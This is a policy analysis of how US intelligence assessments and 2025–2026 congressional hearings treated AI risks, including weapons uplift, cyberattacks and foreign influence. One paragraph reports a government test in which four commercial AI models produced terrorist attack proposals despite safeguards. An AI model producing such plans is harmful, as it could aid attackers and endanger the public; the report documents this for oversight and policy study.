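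The clearest official statement about terrorists came much later, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). The committee's leading Republicans and Democrats produced it for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. They write that technology in general has "lowered the barriers to entry" for many kinds of attackers by making available what once required a state's support, special training or large facilities. They also expect AI to speed up the growth in cyberattacks.

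On weapons, the House Intelligence Committee warns that the most advanced language models could make it "significantly easier for any rogue actor" to develop and carry out more destructive attacks, as quoted in Pearl's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026). *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026), a summary of CNBC's coverage on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the committee's reasoning. Since 2001 the United States has tried to keep terrorists from getting the equipment and expertise to make weapons of mass destruction, and language models could supply some of the expertise. AI companies try to stop their models from helping, but the models are improving quickly and blocking every harmful use is hard.

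This is a reasonable argument about what could happen, but it gives little evidence of how much a model helps in practice. Expertise is also only one obstacle, since a model can't provide materials or a laboratory. Pearl points out that the committee proposes little to address the danger. The committee asks intelligence agencies and policymakers to consider how to prevent misuse, and urges the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Pearl also quotes a sentence about the misuse of biological knowledge as part of the warning on AI, but it comes from a passage on biotechnology, where AI is only part of the concern.

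A test in November 2026 gave some support to the committee's doubts about safeguards. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four produced proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. The test shows that determined users can get around the safeguards. To find out whether AI makes an attack easier, investigators would also need to know how well the same people could have planned one without it.

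Some terrorism researchers expect less dramatic effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will adopt AI as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It also predicts that they will rely on commercial and open-source tools rather than build their own. Those tools would still give them access to very capable models, so the forecast depends a lot on how well companies' safeguards work and how good open models become.

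The best direct evidence on beginners is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), in which 153 people without laboratory experience attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Such trials are valuable because a model can answer written biology questions very well and still be of little use to someone who has never handled the equipment.

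By September 2026, however, Anthropic was treating a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. The threshold does not cover help with inventing new weapons. Anthropic's judgment is a different kind of evidence from a trial, because a company may add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, even if it hasn't demonstrated one.

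The trial and the system card can both be right. Models improved a great deal in the year between them, and a newer model may guide a beginner through problems that an older one could not. The trial found no significant difference, but with only 153 participants it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also studied beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with a current model. Until someone does, the results give good reason to doubt that AI models from mid-2025 helped beginners much, but they offer fairly little reassurance about models from late 2026.

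### Why the agencies may have said so little

ODNI gives no reason for leaving out AI's effects on cyberattacks and weapons development, so any explanation is conjecture.

The assessment's focus on the following year could partly explain its omissions. This explanation is fairly plausible for biological weapons, because Hong and colleagues tested models from that year and found no clear benefit to beginners. But it doesn't explain the omissions on cyberattacks well, since the extortion and the Chinese espionage campaign both took place within the year.

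Secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving out the whole subject, because the DIA discussed AI and biology in an unclassified statement only two months later, and Britain had published its cyber forecast more than a year before. Secrecy could still explain why details are missing.

Priorities may have played a part, since Gabbard had told her staff to concentrate on the most extreme and critical threats, and the report put drug cartels first. But ODNI also included a separate passage on a Russian satellite, still in development, that is meant to carry a nuclear weapon. The agencies were evidently willing to discuss future dangers when they thought the evidence was good enough.

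Thin evidence therefore seems the most likely reason the assessment doesn't cover AI's use in weapons development. It may also be part of the reason the assessment doesn't cover AI's use in cyberattacks, because much of the relevant information was in company records. Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the House Intelligence Committee that the most important data on AI come from private companies. For example, the ransomware was on sale for months before Anthropic disclosed it. Still, the agencies could have used what Microsoft and OpenAI had already published.

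Defense One (2026) noted that the next edition covered AI far more prominently. That edition had the same legal requirement, so the report's format was not the main obstacle to giving AI more attention.

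## How was the assessment received, and what did the next edition change?

Early news coverage of the 2025 assessment focused mainly on China. An article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn led with the agencies' view that China was the top military and cyber threat to the United States, and noted that about a third of the 32 pages were about China. It mentioned China's 2030 goal for AI in the second paragraph and the Chinese military's plans for language models in the fourth. But it left out the ways the agencies believed China and Russia had already used AI, such as China's AI-made news anchors and Russia's deepfakes. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

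### The hearings of March 2025

Congress spent much of its two public hearings on the Signal affair. Representative Rick Crawford, who chaired the House hearing, complained that it had taken up most of the senators' time the day before, according to Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 2*. Many House members then raised it again. When CIA director John Ratcliffe accused Democrats of ignoring the real threats, Representative Chrissy Houlahan replied that she had prepared questions about biosecurity and bioterrorism but had no time to ask them because of the chat. Those questions were probably the House's best chance to discuss AI and biological weapons in public.

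In the Senate session up to noon, Todd Young was the only senator to ask about AI, as part of a broader question about China's technology plans. According to CNN's transcript, Gabbard began her answer by saying China was trying to use "these capabilities" to exploit weaknesses in American infrastructure. She was more likely talking about hacking in general, because she then described footholds that hackers had already gained before mentioning AI by name. But Young had just named AI and biotechnology, so Gabbard may have meant that AI was helping Chinese hackers, which would go further than the written assessment.

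Young took Gabbard's answer as a warning about cyberattacks and China's use of AI for misinformation, although she had not mentioned misinformation. He then asked Ratcliffe where the next technological friction with China would come from, and Ratcliffe named quantum computing and quantum sensing.

In the House, nobody asked about AI as a threat, deepfakes or foreign interference in elections. AI came up twice, when Gabbard included it in a list of Chinese industries and when Ratcliffe described how the CIA uses it to sort and summarise foreign material in more than 225 languages.

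When members discussed the assessment itself, they mostly talked about what it listed first and what it left out. Senator Cotton twice pointed out that drug traffickers were now at the top of the list, and Representative Dan Crenshaw said he was glad to see cartels there. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, saw "a lot of continuity" with the previous year's account of the main threats.

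Senator King said that all 11 earlier assessments from his time on the committee had named climate change as a significant threat, and he asked who had decided to drop it. Gabbard said she had given instructions to focus on the most extreme threats but did not recall telling her staff to leave out climate change.

In the House, André Carson asked why the assessment also left out infectious disease and the causes of migration. Gabbard replied that it focused on direct threats "that we have the ability to affect and impact". This is an odd rule for a threat assessment, because Congress may need to know about a danger even if the government can do little to reduce it. Nobody asked Gabbard whether the rule had affected the coverage of AI, and she did not say.

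### Cuts to the offices that counter foreign influence

Democrats also argued that the administration was weakening the offices that dealt with the threats in the assessment. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration had ousted 130 employees of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which he called directly responsible for taking on the Salt Typhoon hackers, according to Rev. King asked why the administration was undermining CISA's work with the states on elections while the agencies were reporting growing cyber threats. Gabbard replied that she didn't believe any of the witnesses had insight into those staffing decisions, and that "more people doesn't necessarily always mean better effects".

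The next day Representative Joaquin Castro said the administration had shut down the CISA unit responsible for stopping Russian cyberattacks, and that its actions contradicted the assessment. Stacey Plaskett, who represents the US Virgin Islands, made a similar argument about influence abroad, saying Beijing was training Kenyan journalists after the administration had cut American programmes that did the same.

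On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced plans to cut the staff of her office, ODNI, by more than 40 percent and move the core work of its Foreign Malign Influence Center to other parts of the organisation. The center coordinated intelligence on foreign efforts to sway Americans. Her office argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere, and that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

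The changes extended beyond the intelligence agencies. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the administration and the Republican Party had pressed social media companies to end moderation, forced universities to stop monitoring misinformation and closed a key office at the State Department.

The critics' case is plausible but incomplete. Cutting an office contradicts the warning only if the office was doing useful work that nobody else took over. Gabbard's argument about duplication is reasonable in principle, but it would be more convincing with evidence that other offices were now doing the work. In March 2026 the center still had no chief, according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. Warner also complained that the agencies had not responded to his committee's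 requests for briefings on foreign election interference. Neither proves that the work had stopped, but both make it harder to believe that other offices had taken it over.

### AI in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions

The 2025 edition covered some uses of AI less fully than the 2024 edition. In 2024 the agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age". They raised the possibility that it would help develop new chemical weapons, and expected governments to use generative AI to repress their critics abroad.

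A lack of evidence may not fully explain why the agencies left AI's role in weapons development out of the 2025 edition. They had mentioned it as a possibility for chemical weapons a year earlier, and the evidence is unlikely to have weakened since then. Gabbard's instruction to concentrate on the most extreme and direct threats therefore seems to explain more of the omission than the 2025 text alone would suggest.

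Officials also said much more about AI at the 2024 hearing. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire attacks by individuals. Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, said generative AI would "essentially lower the barrier" for actors with fewer resources, including non-state actors. He was talking about election interference, so his remark is not evidence that officials thought AI made weapons easier to develop.

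ODNI (2026) arranged most of the next edition by type of threat and by region instead of by actor, and gave AI its own section, next to quantum computing.

| Subject | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's goal for 2030 | China "almost certainly" has a strategy to become the "most influential AI power" | China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader" |
| Advanced chips | Discussed without reference to AI | Described as the basis of the most advanced AI research |
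| AI in influence operations | Four statements about China and Russia | No meaningful mention, according to Defense One |
| AI in cyberattacks | The phrase "enable attack networks", about the Chinese military | AI could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations" |
| AI and weapons | "Intelligent weapons" and Russian antidrone equipment | AI could help design weapons, and has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts |
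| Human control of AI | Not discussed | "Essential" |

The 2026 section explains why AI matters better than the scattered passages of 2025 did. The agencies connect AI with the chips needed to train large models, which they had not done in 2025. They also warn about AI acting without enough human control. But much of the section is about the economy and the benefits of AI, including its use by intelligence analysts. The agencies name only one rival, China, and do not mention terrorists or criminals. They also dropped "almost certainly" from the statement about the 2030 goal, so readers can't tell whether they had become more confident or had only reworded the sentence.

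Defense One's comparison of the editions is only partly right that the 2025 edition noted Russian deepfakes without describing "the intent or consequences". The agencies wrote that Russia made deepfakes for misinformation and influence operations, but they did not say whether the deepfakes had fooled or persuaded anyone. Defense One also calls Russia's battlefield use of AI "pioneering", whereas the agencies had called it "nascent".

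### Cyberattacks and weapons in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition's separate section on cyber threats does not mention AI. The agencies report that ransomware groups are moving to faster, more frequent attacks, and that North Korean IT workers use false credentials to get jobs at foreign companies. AI could plausibly contribute to both, and Anthropic had already reported that AI was helping the North Korean workers.

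Gabbard herself linked AI to cyber threats when she presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026. She said AI "will likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain", with attackers and defenders both using it to work faster and more effectively (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). This judgment was much clearer than anything in the 2025 assessment or her testimony that year.

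Her example was the extortion operation that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. The case does not appear in the AI, cyber or weapons sections of the written assessment. Gabbard attributed it only to "cyber actors", which is consistent with Anthropic's account. Defense One calls the operation "China-run", but Gabbard did not say that and Anthropic did not blame any government. The reporter may have confused it with the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

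A review in The National Interest (2026) gave the edition's analysis of cyber threats "a strong grade" but criticised the agencies for hedging about specific operations under way. The praise is fair for the description of who is attacking the United States. The section is less useful on how attacks are changing, since Gabbard had to supply the point about AI in her testimony.

The statement about weapons is vaguer. ODNI writes that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design", and Gabbard repeated this almost word for word. The sentence appears in a passage about the defence industry, so it most naturally refers to engineers designing military equipment. It could cover chemical or biological weapons, but the agencies don't say so. The phrase "has the potential" commits them to very little and isn't on their probability scale.

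The section on weapons of mass destruction doesn't mention AI either. It warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats, and lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing. Scientists use AI in several of these fields, so the agencies may have considered it part of the subject. But the section contains no judgment on whether AI would help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

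The agencies were more direct about other technologies. They wrote that "lower barriers to entry" had allowed more countries and non-state groups to use space technology, including for drug trafficking and terrorism. They also expected drones, combined with commercial satellite images and AI, to let many militaries conduct surveillance and targeting in real time. They therefore expected AI to help spread a military capability, but for finding targets rather than developing weapons.

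### Elections and influence operations in the 2026 edition

The next edition gave AI more prominence but dropped foreign threats to elections. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) described this as the first such omission in nearly a decade, and it came in a midterm election year. At the hearing, Warner asked Gabbard whether she was saying there was no foreign threat to the midterms. She replied that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats", according to The Record. She added that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence that showed a potential foreign threat.

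Her reply explained the omission without answering the question, because she did not say whether the agencies thought the threat existed but ranked too low to be included. Warner gave a harsher explanation, saying the Intelligence Community was "no longer being allowed to speak honestly about it".

Public evidence shows that the administration's priorities shaped the assessment, but not that anyone ordered the agencies to stay silent. Gabbard told the committee that the assessment's structure followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to the homeland. In the foreword, ODNI warns against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States or matters equally to it. This is sensible advice, but if the assessment's priorities come from the President's strategy, a subject's absence doesn't show that analysts consider it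 unimportant.

Elections were also a sensitive subject for Gabbard. In January 2026 she attended an FBI search of a Georgia election office at the centre of Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. She told senators she was there as an observer at the President's request. After the hearing, Warner told reporters he worried that the administration might invent or exaggerate intelligence about foreign interference to justify taking control of elections. This is a different danger from omitting a real threat, and he offered no evidence at the hearing that anyone was planning it.

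Later evidence partly supports both sides. In June 2026 OpenAI reported two Chinese operations that used ChatGPT to influence American political debates, so the threat the agencies described in 2025 had persisted. But the company gave both operations its lowest rating for impact, which fits Gabbard's view that other threats deserved more attention. Neither operation was mainly about the midterms, so they provide little evidence about the specific threat Warner had asked about.

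Gabbard had left office by October 2026, when Jay Clayton was Director of National Intelligence. The next assessment is due on 1 February 2027.
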